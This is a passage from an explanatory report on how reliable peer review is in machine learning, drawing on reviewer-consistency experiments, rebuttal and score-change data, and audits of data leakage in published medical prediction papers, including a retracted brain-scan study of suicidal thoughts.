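The NeurIPS committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly on which ones to reject. If the conference had run its review again with different people, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed.

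Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the 2014 scores to find out why. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

*score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper*

They then estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. Once they had corrected for leniency, individual opinion made up about half of the variance in scores (1.27 out of 2.55). When they simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper and this much variation in individual opinion, a second committee accepted a little over 60% of the papers that the first had accepted, so differences of opinion alone could explain most of the inconsistency.

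The 2014 experiment was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would accept anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of the papers the first had accepted. The 2021 experiment had five times as many papers, and the result was nearly the same, about half. One flaw in the 2021 experiment was that some authors put more effort into responding to the committee that liked their paper better, and for 50 papers they responded only to that committee. No conference seems to have repeated the experiment on this scale since.

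### Disagreement and missed errors

Agreement between reviewers can be low even when none of them has missed an error. Suppose two reviewers read the pneumonia paper, and both notice that the team tested its model at only one hospital. One thinks the method is original enough to publish anyway, and the other doesn't. Checking the data again won't settle this, because they disagree about merit. Now suppose only one of them notices that the same patients appear in the training and test sets. Their scores may differ by just as much, but the reviewer who missed the overlap would probably change the score after reading the other's report.

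Separate NeurIPS committees reached different decisions on 203 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of these papers what the other committee had written, and got feedback on 99 of the papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee was right. Some chairs described cases where one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how many.

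When the two committees split on a paper, NeurIPS accepted it unless the committee that wanted to reject it had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. The chairs rejected four papers for this reason, about 2% of the splits. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both papers. These six cases can't show how often reviewers miss serious errors, because the experiment could not detect flaws that both committees missed.

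Two committees that both miss a leak will agree about it, so agreement doesn't show that reviewers catch errors. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point with an imaginary conference that accepts papers based on how many references they contain. Its committees would always agree, but their decisions would be worthless.

Ethics flags come closer to testing what reviewers notice. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers could flag a paper for separate ethics review, for example because of privacy or harmful uses. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags weren't random. Some reviewers who didn't flag a paper that the other committee flagged may have seen the same issue and judged it too minor to report.

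When a paper gets mixed scores, the area chair has to work out what kind of disagreement produced them. Sun and Kejriwal, in *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, studied 775 ICLR 2019 submissions whose scores all fell between 4 and 7 out of 10. Reviewers disagreed more about the rejected papers, whose scores had an average standard deviation of 0.80, compared with 0.59 for the accepted ones. This may be because chairs take a lone critic seriously. But a paper in this range usually needs several 6s and 7s to be accepted, which leaves less room for its scores to vary. The same pattern could therefore appear even if chairs looked only at the average.

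### Rating the reviews themselves

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether experienced researchers at NeurIPS 2022 could judge a review's quality by reading it. They took ten reviews of 200 to 300 words and padded them to 600 to 850 words by repeating instructions and copying in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padding contained no new criticism, but the padded reviews scored an average of 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals. Raters also gave the padded versions higher marks on every criterion, including how well the reviewer had understood the paper and supported the comments.

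Authors were even less reliable at judging reviews. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews that other people had rated about equally, with one review in each pair recommending acceptance and the other rejection. Authors gave the favourable reviews of their own papers an average rating of 4.65 and the unfavourable ones 3.24. A reviewer who finds a fatal leak in a paper can therefore expect a poor rating from its authors.

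A high rating or a long report may not mean that a reviewer found more errors. In the BMJ trial, reviewers who trained at home found nearly 50% more errors than the control group on the second paper, but editors rated their reviews only 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale. That was less than the 0.4 points that Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

### How much three reviewers find together

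Most papers get several reviewers, who together can find more errors than one would alone. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of finding an error, independently of one another, all three miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34, so the panel finds it 66% of the time.

A panel with the same average can find far fewer errors. Suppose none of the three reviewers has the knowledge to spot half of the errors, and each independently has a 60% chance of finding any given error in the other half. Each reviewer still finds 30% of all errors on average, but the panel finds 94% of the detectable half (1 − 0.4³) and none of the rest, or 47% overall.

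In the second case, adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps. It helps much more to replace one of the three with a specialist from another field who has a 0.6 chance of finding each hidden error, even if that specialist finds no other errors.

| Panel | Every error equally visible | Half of errors hidden from the original reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar reviewers | 66% | 47% |
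| Six similar reviewers | 88% | 50% |
| Two similar reviewers and one from another field | 66% | 72% |

Real panels fall somewhere between these two cases, but the BMJ results suggest that some errors are much easier to find than others. Reviewers found biased randomisation much more often than the average error, and did poorly on the study's context. If many reviewers miss the same errors, multiplying their individual chances of missing an error overstates the panel's chance of catching it.

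For a paper on a medical or engineering use of machine learning, the errors that reviewers miss may depend on who is on the panel. Three machine learning researchers could check how the team tuned its pneumonia model but never ask which patients had their X-rays taken in bed, while three radiologists might ask about the X-rays and overlook the tuning. Or suppose a team uses recorded flights to train a model to predict when two aircraft will come too close. An air traffic controller would know that in many of those recordings a controller had already stepped in to keep the aircraft apart, so some of the most dangerous situations look safe in the data. A reviewer who knew only the statistics could miss this. The same reasoning supports adding a statistical reviewer to a panel of clinicians.

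A specialist who finds a hidden error will be the only one to report it, and the editor or area chair then has to believe one reviewer over two who saw nothing wrong. Often only one reviewer reports an error even when every error is equally visible. If three reviewers each have an independent 0.3 chance of finding an error, exactly one of them finds it 44% of the time, which is two-thirds of the cases in which anyone finds it.

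Some errors can be found only with both medical and machine learning knowledge. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics. A doctor knows that staff often give antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, but may not realise that this can inflate the model's measured accuracy. A machine learning researcher knows that a model mustn't use information that depends on the outcome it predicts, but may assume antibiotics are an ordinary part of the patient's history. Each could read the paper carefully and still approve it. They would probably find the error only by discussing the inputs with each other.

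## What reviewers ask for and what authors then do

After a reviewer finds a problem, the authors decide whether to fix it. Suppose a reviewer of the pneumonia paper asks its authors to split the X-rays by patient, test the model at a second hospital and release the code. The authors can do these things before they reply, promise to do them later, argue that they aren't needed, or say nothing.

Researchers have followed thousands of such requests at ICLR and at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. Their data cover machine learning in general, with no separate results for papers on medicine or driving. Medical authors may find some requests harder to meet. In 2025, ICLR authors had about two weeks to respond, plus an extension. That is enough time to split the X-rays again but rarely enough to get scans from another hospital.

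### How authors answer

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RBTACT*, built a dataset called RMR-75K to train a language model to write reviews that authors can act on. It pairs 75,542 points from ICLR 2024 reviews with the passages in which authors answered them, across 4,825 papers. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, helped to separate the reviewers' points and match them to replies. It then labelled each pair by the subject of the request and by what the authors said they had done about it:

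- **Concrete revision:** the authors point to something they have already changed or added, such as a new table.
- **Specific plan:** they say what they will change and where.
- **Vague promise:** they say they will improve the paper, without details.
- **Defence without change:** they argue that the paper already deals with the point or is right as it stands.
- **Deflection:** they call the point out of scope or blame the reviewer's reading, and offer no change.

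| Subject of the request | Points | Concrete revision | Specific plan | Vague promise | Defence without change | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 25,160 | 47.9% | 9.0% | 1.6% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Theory | 12,822 | 33.2% | 8.7% | 2.2% | 53.5% | 2.5% |
| Evaluation | 11,257 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 1.5% | 46.6% | 1.5% |
| Novelty | 8,585 | 32.9% | 10.2% | 2.2% | 53.3% | 1.4% |
| Writing | 8,540 | 55.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% | 23.4% | 0.8% |
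| Presentation | 4,776 | 60.6% | 16.8% | 5.4% | 16.4% | 0.8% |
| Reproducibility | 4,402 | 45.6% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
| All | 75,542 | 44.3% | 10.0% | 2.7% | 41.1% | 1.8% |

Three of these subjects matter most for whether a result holds up. "Experiments" includes missing comparisons and unclear data splits, so reviewers would normally raise suspected leakage there. "Evaluation" covers problems with how results were measured and interpreted, such as missing error bars or claims that go beyond the results. "Reproducibility" covers missing code, settings and details of data preparation.

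Authors reported a concrete revision somewhat more often in response to points about experiments than to points about evaluation, and they defended their evaluation more often than their experiments. They can answer a request for another experiment by running it, but a reviewer who says that the results don't support a claim is asking them to give up part of that claim. Authors also defended themselves on four in ten points about reproducibility, which is more surprising because adding a missing setting takes very little work. Some of them were probably pointing to an appendix that the reviewer hadn't read.

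Authors are sometimes right to defend a paper without changing it. The reviewer who suspected overlapping patients in the pathology paper was probably mistaken, and authors in that position should say so. RMR-75K doesn't distinguish good defences from bad ones, or requests to fix leakage from requests for one more baseline.

The table probably makes authors look more responsive than they were. GPT-5 labelled a reply as a concrete revision if the authors said they had made one. ICLR allows revisions during the discussion, so these claims are plausible, but nobody checked them against the papers. GPT-5's labels for the authors' reactions matched human judgement 89% of the time.

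Wu and colleagues also dropped every point for which they found no matching reply, so their dataset has no category for requests that authors ignored. Such requests may be common. In data that Kargaran and colleagues collected from the same conference, authors left about 20% of reviews unanswered. If authors also ignored a tenth of the requests about experiments in the reviews they did answer, the share of those requests that led to a reported revision would fall from 47.9% to 43.1%.

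### Whether scores change

Most reviewers keep their scores after the rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues archived the original ICLR scores and found that 81% stayed the same in 2024 and 75% in 2025. Almost all the others went up, and about 1% went down in either year. Reviewers seem to have been even less flexible a decade ago. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that 1,193 of 12,154 reviews, about 10%, changed after the rebuttals. At EMNLP 2025, the score changed in 29.7% of reviews, usually by half a point (Lu, 2026, *From peer review nuances to best practices*).

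A few changed scores can still change the decision on many papers, because averages bunch around the acceptance threshold. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as if it accepted the papers with the highest average scores. In that model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's score by one level would flip the decision on about 30% of papers. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, and in Kargaran and colleagues' data, nearly 20% of the papers ranked in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of that group afterwards.

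In 2025, ICLR accepted 56% of papers whose average score rose and 8% of those whose average stayed the same. Papers whose scores rose had also started higher, at 5.2 on average compared with 4.3, so the difference can't all be attributed to the rebuttals.

The best predictor of a change in a reviewer's score was the initial score itself, followed by the other reviewers' average. Reviewers who started low while the others started high were especially likely to raise their scores. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) had found much the same at ACL 2018, another language technology conference, where the gap between a reviewer's score and the others' scores mattered considerably more than how convincing, specific or polite the authors' response was.

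At ICLR, authors' clarifications were associated with higher scores when backed by evidence, while vague defences were associated with unchanged scores, although these estimates varied a lot between runs of the analysis. Promises of future changes had a weak and uncertain association with higher scores.

This pattern is worrying when only one reviewer, a specialist, notices that the same patients appear in the training and test sets. That reviewer would start with a low score among high ones, the position from which reviewers most often raise their scores. A rise could have an innocent explanation, since the authors may have fixed the leak, and a low score has more room to rise than to fall. Kargaran and colleagues had no comparison group of reviewers who never saw each other's scores, so they can't say how much of the change is due to conformity. But they found that many changes, mostly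 increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release, too soon for most authors to have written a reply.

An unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because many reviewers never answer the rebuttal. At ICLR, reviewers joined the discussion for 40% of reviews in 2024 and 51% in 2025. Reviewers who didn't reply may have found the rebuttal unconvincing, or may not have read it.

Some reviewers make new requests too late for authors to meet them. *Position* (2026), which argues for rewarding good reviewers with credits, describes a split decision at a major machine learning conference. Two negative reviewers had only acknowledged the rebuttal. When a colleague pressed them in the private discussion to explain their remaining concerns, they named specific experiments they thought were missing. The colleague saw merit in the suggestions but objected that the authors could no longer respond.

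### Promises and the final paper

A reviewer may raise a score because the authors have promised an experiment that they have yet to run and add to the paper. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) used language models to check whether authors kept their commitments. One model picked out the commitments in each rebuttal, and another read the final paper and marked each promised change as present or absent.

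They found 84,739 commitments in the rebuttals for 7,192 ICLR 2025 papers, an average of nearly 12 per paper and a maximum of 59. They found 4,320 in 1,050 EMNLP 2024 papers, or about four per paper. The model classified about 24% of the ICLR commitments and 27% of the EMNLP ones as unfulfilled. The next table divides the unfulfilled commitments by kind.

| What was missing | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
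|---|---|---|
| Experiments or comparisons | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Discussion or limitations | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Figures or examples | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Changes to structure or appendix | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Explanations of concepts | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Corrections to wording | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Code or data | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Citations | 3.6% | 5.9% |
| Theory or proofs | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Other | 6.8% | 4.9% |

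Chen and Gurevych don't report how many commitments of each kind authors made, so nobody can work out the failure rates from their table. Experiments account for the most broken promises, but they were also the most common thing to promise, so they may not be the promises authors are most likely to break. For example, if authors promised 1,000 experiments and failed to deliver 20% of them, 200 would be missing. If they promised 100 code releases and failed to deliver half, only 50 would be missing, despite the much higher failure rate.

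Omitting a limitation is harder to excuse than omitting an experiment. An experiment may fail or need more computing time than the team has, but the team can admit in one sentence that its pneumonia model has been tested at only one hospital.

The audit's definition of a promise makes it unclear what counts as a broken one. The instructions to the extracting model included "We have added" and "We push this to future work" among the examples of promises. Authors who write "We have added" have usually made the change already, so counting these statements makes authors look more reliable. Authors who write "We push this to future work" are declining to do that work in this paper, and a model that looks for it in the final version might wrongly record a broken promise.

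The second is the choice of papers. The acceptance rate that Kargaran and colleagues report implies that ICLR accepted only about 3,700 papers in 2025, so nearly half of the 7,192 papers in the audit must have been rejected or withdrawn. Those papers have no camera-ready version in which authors could make any additions they had promised upon acceptance. The EMNLP sample avoids this problem because it contains only accepted papers.

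### How much of the 24% could be error

The model that checked the final papers makes mistakes, which could affect the result more than either of those choices. Chen and Gurevych describe language models as about 75% accurate at this kind of task. To get that figure, they sampled 600 commitments and had them annotated by native English speakers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Human evaluators then accepted 73% of the annotators' answers as correct, and three language models accepted between 74% and 78%.

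So the 75% measures how often a model agreed with crowdworkers, who may have known little about machine learning, rather than how often it was right about what a paper contained. The model that produced the 24% figure, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3, was not among the three, so its accuracy could be better or worse.

Still, 75% is the only estimate available, and it is worth working out what it would imply. The model can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a broken promise, or it can raise a false alarm about a promise that the authors kept. The share of promises it flags as broken is then:

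*flagged share = true share broken × catch rate + true share kept × false alarm rate*

Suppose the model correctly flags 75% of broken promises and wrongly flags 25% of kept ones. If every author kept every promise, it would still flag 25% of promises as broken, slightly more than the 24% it flagged at ICLR.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction for this kind of error. Applied to broken promises, it becomes:

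*true share broken = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

For ICLR this gives (0.241 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25), or about −0.02, which is effectively zero. The table shows the result for other error rates.

| Broken promises caught | False alarms on kept promises | True share broken, ICLR | True share broken, EMNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 7% | 12% |
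| 90% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% | 35% | 43% |

In the last row, the model rarely flags a kept promise as broken but misses half of the broken ones. Its overall accuracy would then be 76% at ICLR and 73% at EMNLP, about the same as in the first row. An accuracy of around 75% could therefore mean that authors break almost none of their promises or more than a third of them, depending on which mistake the model makes more often.

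The true share is very unlikely to be zero. In Chen and Gurevych's sample checklist, authors had promised to test their method on the MovieCoref dataset, and the system found no mention of it in the final paper. An omission like that is easy to confirm by searching for the name, but other cases are much less clear. Authors may run two of three promised experiments, or reword a result and move it to the appendix. To get a usable figure, researchers who know the field would have to check a few hundred commitments against the papers and count the two kinds of mistake separately.

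Chen and Gurevych argue that 75% accuracy is enough to spare most authors excessive false alarms. That seems optimistic for ICLR, where the median paper had 11 commitments. If the model had an independent 25% chance of wrongly flagging each kept promise, only about 4% of authors who kept all 11 would receive no false flags (0.75¹¹). *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, cites the roughly 25% of unfulfilled commitments in its discussion of rebuttals but doesn't mention the model's error rate.

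### What authors edit

Another way to check whether authors follow through is to start from their edits. *Author-in-the-Loop Response Generation and Evaluation* (Ruan and Gurevych, 2026) matched reviewers' comments and authors' replies to the sentences that changed between versions of a paper. For EMNLP 2024, it linked at least one edit to 1,933 of 2,108 exchanges, or 92%. That sounds much better than the audit's result for the same conference, where the model judged 73% of commitments fulfilled.

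The two figures measure different things. An edit counts as linked if it is relevant to the exchange, so authors who promised an experiment but only added a sentence about it could still be among the 92%. On average, the software linked nearly nine edits to each of these exchanges. When people checked a sample of the links, 86% of those from EMNLP were correct. Ruan and Gurevych also built their exchanges from replies that quoted the reviewer, and authors who quote a criticism before answering it may be more diligent than most.

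They did the same for PeerJ, a journal that covers several sciences, and linked edits to 97% of exchanges there, though only 71% of the links they checked were correct. Journal replies mostly describe edits authors have already made. *ARIES* (2023), an earlier dataset, matched 3,900 reviewer comments to edits in computer science papers with 92% precision, but it can't show how many comments led to no edit.

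The edits go beyond polishing. Lu compared the first drafts of EMNLP 2025 papers with their camera-ready versions on a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1 (completely different text). The median change was 0.31 in sections such as methods and results, and 0.13 in introductions and conclusions. Papers with middling to low initial scores tended to change most in length. This is consistent with authors responding to criticism, though weaker drafts may also have had more unfinished work.

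### After a rejection

After a conference rejects a paper, the authors no longer have to respond to its reviewers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched for later public versions of 1,857 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns, such as privacy or harmful uses. They confirmed 446 resubmissions by reading each pair of versions.

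In 217 of the 446, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they described or discussed it. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing identifying information, adding safety tests or checking for leakage.

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often conceded part of a criticism during the rebuttal but left the concession out of the resubmission. One author they interviewed, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

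Some of these concerns were probably unjustified, and authors who disagree with a reviewer have little reason to redo their study. Usually only one reviewer had raised the concern. The method also misses authors who abandoned their project because of the criticism. Authors may also fix a technical error sooner than an ethical concern if they expect the next reviewers to spot it too. Even so, reviewers at the next conference normally don't know what the authors conceded at the last one.

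### CoRL's limits on new experiments

The robotics conference CoRL tries to keep new experiments out of rebuttals. It introduced a one-page rebuttal in 2025. CoRL (2025) told authors to use the page to correct factual errors and clarify points, not to present new results, and told reviewers not to request additional experiments. If a reviewer requested them anyway, authors could ignore the request, and area chairs were not to hold the omission against them.

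At CoRL, authors cannot upload a revised paper or answer reviewers individually. They can first make changes in the camera-ready version, if the paper is accepted. CoRL (2026) kept these limits and added a fixed template for the rebuttal page. According to CoRL's *instruction for reviews*, reviewers must now fill in a box after the rebuttal, saying whether it dealt with their concerns and justifying their final recommendation. That should at least make it harder for them to ignore the rebuttal, as many ICLR reviewers seem to do.

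A third of the points in RMR-75K were about experiments, so CoRL's rule would rule out the largest group of ICLR requests. It protects authors from having to run hurried experiments that nobody has time to check, and gives reviewers less reason to accept a paper based on results that don't exist yet.

CoRL's rule has a drawback when a missing experiment bears on safety. Suppose a team presents a system that plans a car's path and has tested it only in dry weather. An ICLR reviewer could ask for tests in rain and might see the results before deciding, while a CoRL reviewer has to judge the paper without them. CoRL's rule is stricter if reviewers reject papers that lack an essential test, but if they give the authors the benefit of the doubt, the paper may appear with no rain test. There seems to be no published study of which happens more often, or of how many CoRL authors keep their promises.

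Other conferences fall in between. CVPR tells reviewers not to demand substantial new experiments but lets them ask for small, reasonable checks. ICML allows a rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer and a second reply from the authors, each of up to 5,000 characters. MICCAI 2025 made a response optional for papers accepted in the first round, so criticism of a medical imaging paper can go unanswered.

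### Preprints and published medical papers

Many medical researchers post a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed, before a journal publishes their paper. Comparing the two versions would show how much clinical prediction papers improve between preprint and publication, but nobody seems to have done this for a sample of them, and the history of the pathology paper is only one case.

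The closest evidence comes from other kinds of medical study. *Large Language Models in Lung Cancer*, a systematic review, assessed several possible sources of bias in each study. It rated the risk as high or unclear in 29% of judgements on conference papers and preprints (18 of 63) and 26% of those on journal papers (34 of 133). The difference is too small to mean much, and the two groups contained different studies, not two versions of the same ones. Peer reviewers had presumably also read many of the conference papers.

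*An evaluation of the preprints* compared the preprint and published versions of studies from the start of the 2022 mpox outbreak. Four of the seven cross-sectional studies, which examine a group of people at one point in time, scored one or two points higher for quality once published. The only case-control study, which compared people with and without a condition, scored the same in both versions.

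The four studies scored higher because the published versions gave details that the preprints had left out, such as the sample size. Those details help readers judge a study, but adding them doesn't make the study less biased. A clinical prediction paper could score higher in the same way if its authors added the number of patients with missing blood results, without changing the model or its test.

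## Flaws later found in published medical papers

Specialists have re-examined hundreds of published medical papers that use machine learning. One flaw they found, data leakage, occurs in many fields.

### Eight kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects the leaks that earlier audits had found and sorts them into eight types. In the table, the examples about blood pressure, tumour slides and autism come from real studies, and the rest are hypothetical.

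| Type of leakage | Medical example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | A team builds a heart attack model from 800 patients and reports how well it fits the same 800. |
| Preparing training and test data together | A team has few cases of a rare complication and copies them before splitting the data, so one patient's record lands in both sets. |
| Choosing inputs with the help of the test data | A team picks the 20 genes that best separate tumours from healthy tissue in all its patients, then tests the model on some of those patients. |
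| Duplicate records | A team merges two public X-ray collections without noticing that they share images. |
| Inputs the model should not have | A model predicts high blood pressure, and one of its inputs is whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure. |
| Training on the future | A team trains its model on patients from 2023 and tests it on patients from 2019. |
| Related training and test samples | A model predicts gene mutations from tumour slides, and slides from the same patient appear in both sets. |
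| Unrepresentative test set | A team tests an autism model after removing the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. |

Removing borderline cases stretches the usual meaning of leakage, since it doesn't give the model any information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because, like other types of leakage, it produces a score that the model wouldn't achieve among the people the claim is about. For the same reason, they include testing at one location to support claims about other locations, which many medical researchers would call a lack of external validation.

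It takes medical knowledge to spot an input the model shouldn't have, such as the antibiotics in the sepsis example. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't divide this type any further because whether an input is legitimate depends so much on the problem.

### Why 648 papers is not a rate

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews that reported leakage in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) still gives 648 as the latest count.

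Neither total measures how common leakage is, because both depend on which papers people checked. One review of legal papers contributed 156 of the 648, or nearly a quarter. Most of the 30 fields are medical, but this doesn't mean that medical researchers are unusually careless. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, suggests that medical fields make up most of the list because their researchers put more effort into checking earlier work.

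Some of the medical audits on the list state how many papers they examined, so the share of papers with flaws can be calculated for each. It ranges from 15% (18 of 122 neuroimaging papers) to 88% (21 of 24 papers in a review listed under medicine). Averaging these rates wouldn't help much. Auditors prefer troubled topics, which raises the rates, but most read only the papers and not the code, which lowers them. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound.

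The count also weights every leak equally, although some barely affect the results. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured the effects of leakage across 2,047 datasets. Using test results to choose a model or its settings raised the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.045. In at least one comparison, preparing the whole dataset before splitting it led to slightly lower scores than the correct procedure.

### Emotions in a watermelon

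Leakage can do far more damage when a dataset contains many samples from the same person. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 papers that used DEAP, a popular public dataset, to recognise emotions from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. They found that 88 of the papers had at least one of four errors that let test data influence the model.

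The most common error, in 58 papers, came from cutting each recording into short segments. This provides more training examples and does no harm if all the segments of a recording go into the same set, either training or test. But these teams appear to have shuffled the segments before splitting them into the two sets, so the model was trained on some segments of a recording and tested on others.

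Khan and colleagues reproduced the error with a simple model that classified whether a person felt good or bad. Without segmentation, its accuracy was about 53%, barely better than guessing. With six shuffled segments per recording, accuracy rose above 90%, and with 60 it came close to 100%. When they kept all segments from each recording together, accuracy stayed at about 52% regardless of the number of segments.

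Researchers attached EEG sensors to a watermelon and gave the recordings random labels. Shuffling segments of the recordings inflated the models' accuracy. Another error, using the test data to help choose the models' inputs, added 17 percentage points to accuracy on the watermelon data. The models had learned to recognise individual recordings rather than emotions.

Khan and colleagues blame careless reviewers. They have a good case, since they identified the errors from the published text, which the reviewers had also read. Seven papers even reported results whose margins of error overlapped with guessing, without acknowledging it. But the papers' descriptions were often vague, and Khan and colleagues admit they can't be certain that every suspected error occurred. They also didn't see the reviewers' reports, so some reviewers may have objected and been overruled.

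Alzheimer's research has a similar problem, because a brain scan consists of many slices and patients often have several scans. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) rated 44 studies by their risk of leakage. Average accuracy was 78.5% in the 27 studies at low risk and 91.3% in the 11 at moderate risk. The six at high risk reported accuracies between 95% and 99%. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) also found higher reported accuracy in kidney disease papers with worse leakage.

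These comparisons involve different studies, some of which may have had easier tasks, such as telling advanced dementia from normal ageing rather than spotting the earliest signs. One study in the Alzheimer's review gives better evidence because its authors split the same data both ways. Accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when they kept each person's data on the same side of the split.

Young and colleagues also report that the share of studies with high-risk methods fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The earlier period included only three studies, two of which had high-risk methods. The low recent rate is encouraging, but the earlier sample is too small to show how much the field has improved.

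### COVID-19 models and more recent reviews

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to detect the disease on chest scans or predict which patients would become severely ill. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues audited 62 papers on chest X-rays and CT scans and concluded that none of the models was ready for clinical use. Princeton University's list records leakage in 16 of those papers, including missing test sets, duplicate images and unrepresentative samples. In a review that they kept updating in the BMJ, Laure Wynants and colleagues rated most of the COVID-19 prediction models they examined at high risk of bias.

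These audits are limited evidence about peer review because both included preprints, which reviewers might not have seen yet, and journals were rushing to handle pandemic papers. More recent reviews of medical papers from less hurried periods still find basic omissions.

*Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) checked whether cancer researchers had enough patients to build their models. With too few, a model learns patterns particular to those patients, and its predictions for new patients become too extreme. In one example, a model uses 37 patient characteristics to predict lung cancer, which 5% of people in the study will develop. Building it would require at least 21,586 people, including about 1,080 who develop the disease.

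Tsegaye and colleagues examined 36 machine learning papers from December 2022. Only one gave a reason for its sample size. Just 17 contained enough information to calculate the minimum sample size, and five of those met it. The typical shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. The true shortfall is probably larger, because the minimum was calculated for regression and machine learning usually needs more data.

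Many authors also don't say who should use their model. *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology* covers 436 papers from 2023 that used a US cancer registry to build models, mostly by regression. In 94%, the first author worked in China. Only 6% of those papers named a clinical setting for the model, and 22% tested it on Chinese patients. Researchers published 37 models from this registry in 2016 and more than 700 in 2023. A reviewer doesn't need the data to notice that a paper names no intended users.

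External validation remains rare in some areas. Young and colleagues found it in seven of the 44 Alzheimer's studies. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of models that measure bone loss on dental X-rays, found it in only two studies. Only four of the review's 16 papers confirmed that the researchers had kept each patient's X-rays together when splitting the data.

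*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* gives a much more favorable assessment, rating 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. Neuroimaging researchers may have become more careful, but the ratings relied on how authors described their data splits, and a team can describe a split correctly but make a mistake in the code.

### A brain-scan test for suicidal thoughts

Researchers found errors that reviewers had missed in a 2017 Nature Human Behaviour study, which was later retracted. Marcel Just and colleagues had scanned people's brains while they thought about words such as "death", then used a machine learning model to identify who had suicidal thoughts. They reported 91% accuracy, but the sample included only 17 people who had such thoughts and 17 who didn't.

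The team had tested the model by training it on 33 of the 34 people, predicting the group of the person left out, and repeating this for everyone. That would have been a fair test if the team had fixed the model's inputs beforehand, but the final model used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. In *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, Verstynen and Körding (2021) concluded that the team had chosen these by checking which ones gave the best results across all 34 people, so the data from each person left out had already influenced the choice of inputs.

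Choosing inputs this way can easily make a model look accurate by chance. There are more than 30 billion ways to choose six words from 30 and five regions from 25. A model that guessed at random would classify at least 31 of 34 people correctly about once in 2.6 million attempts, so a search through that many combinations could easily find one that does this well by luck. The team's search tried far fewer combinations, and many of them overlap, but it kept whichever inputs worked best at each step.

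Verstynen and Körding reran the analysis with the team's data and as much of its code as the team had released. Accuracy was 91% with the chosen words and regions. It fell to 59% with all the words but only the chosen regions, and to 65% with the chosen words and all the regions. Using every word and every region removed the problem, and accuracy was then 41%, which is within the range expected from guessing for 34 people.

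Correction was slow, as Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) recounts:

- **2017:** Researchers began to question the small sample online soon after publication.
- **2018:** A letter in the journal raised possible bias in the methods. Just and colleagues defended their work.
- **April 2020:** Verstynen had been looking for an example to use in a data science course and noticed signs of a leak in the study. Körding tried to reproduce the result, failed, and emailed the authors about both problems. They thanked him, and he heard nothing more.
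- **Summer 2020:** Verstynen and Körding submitted their critique to the journal.
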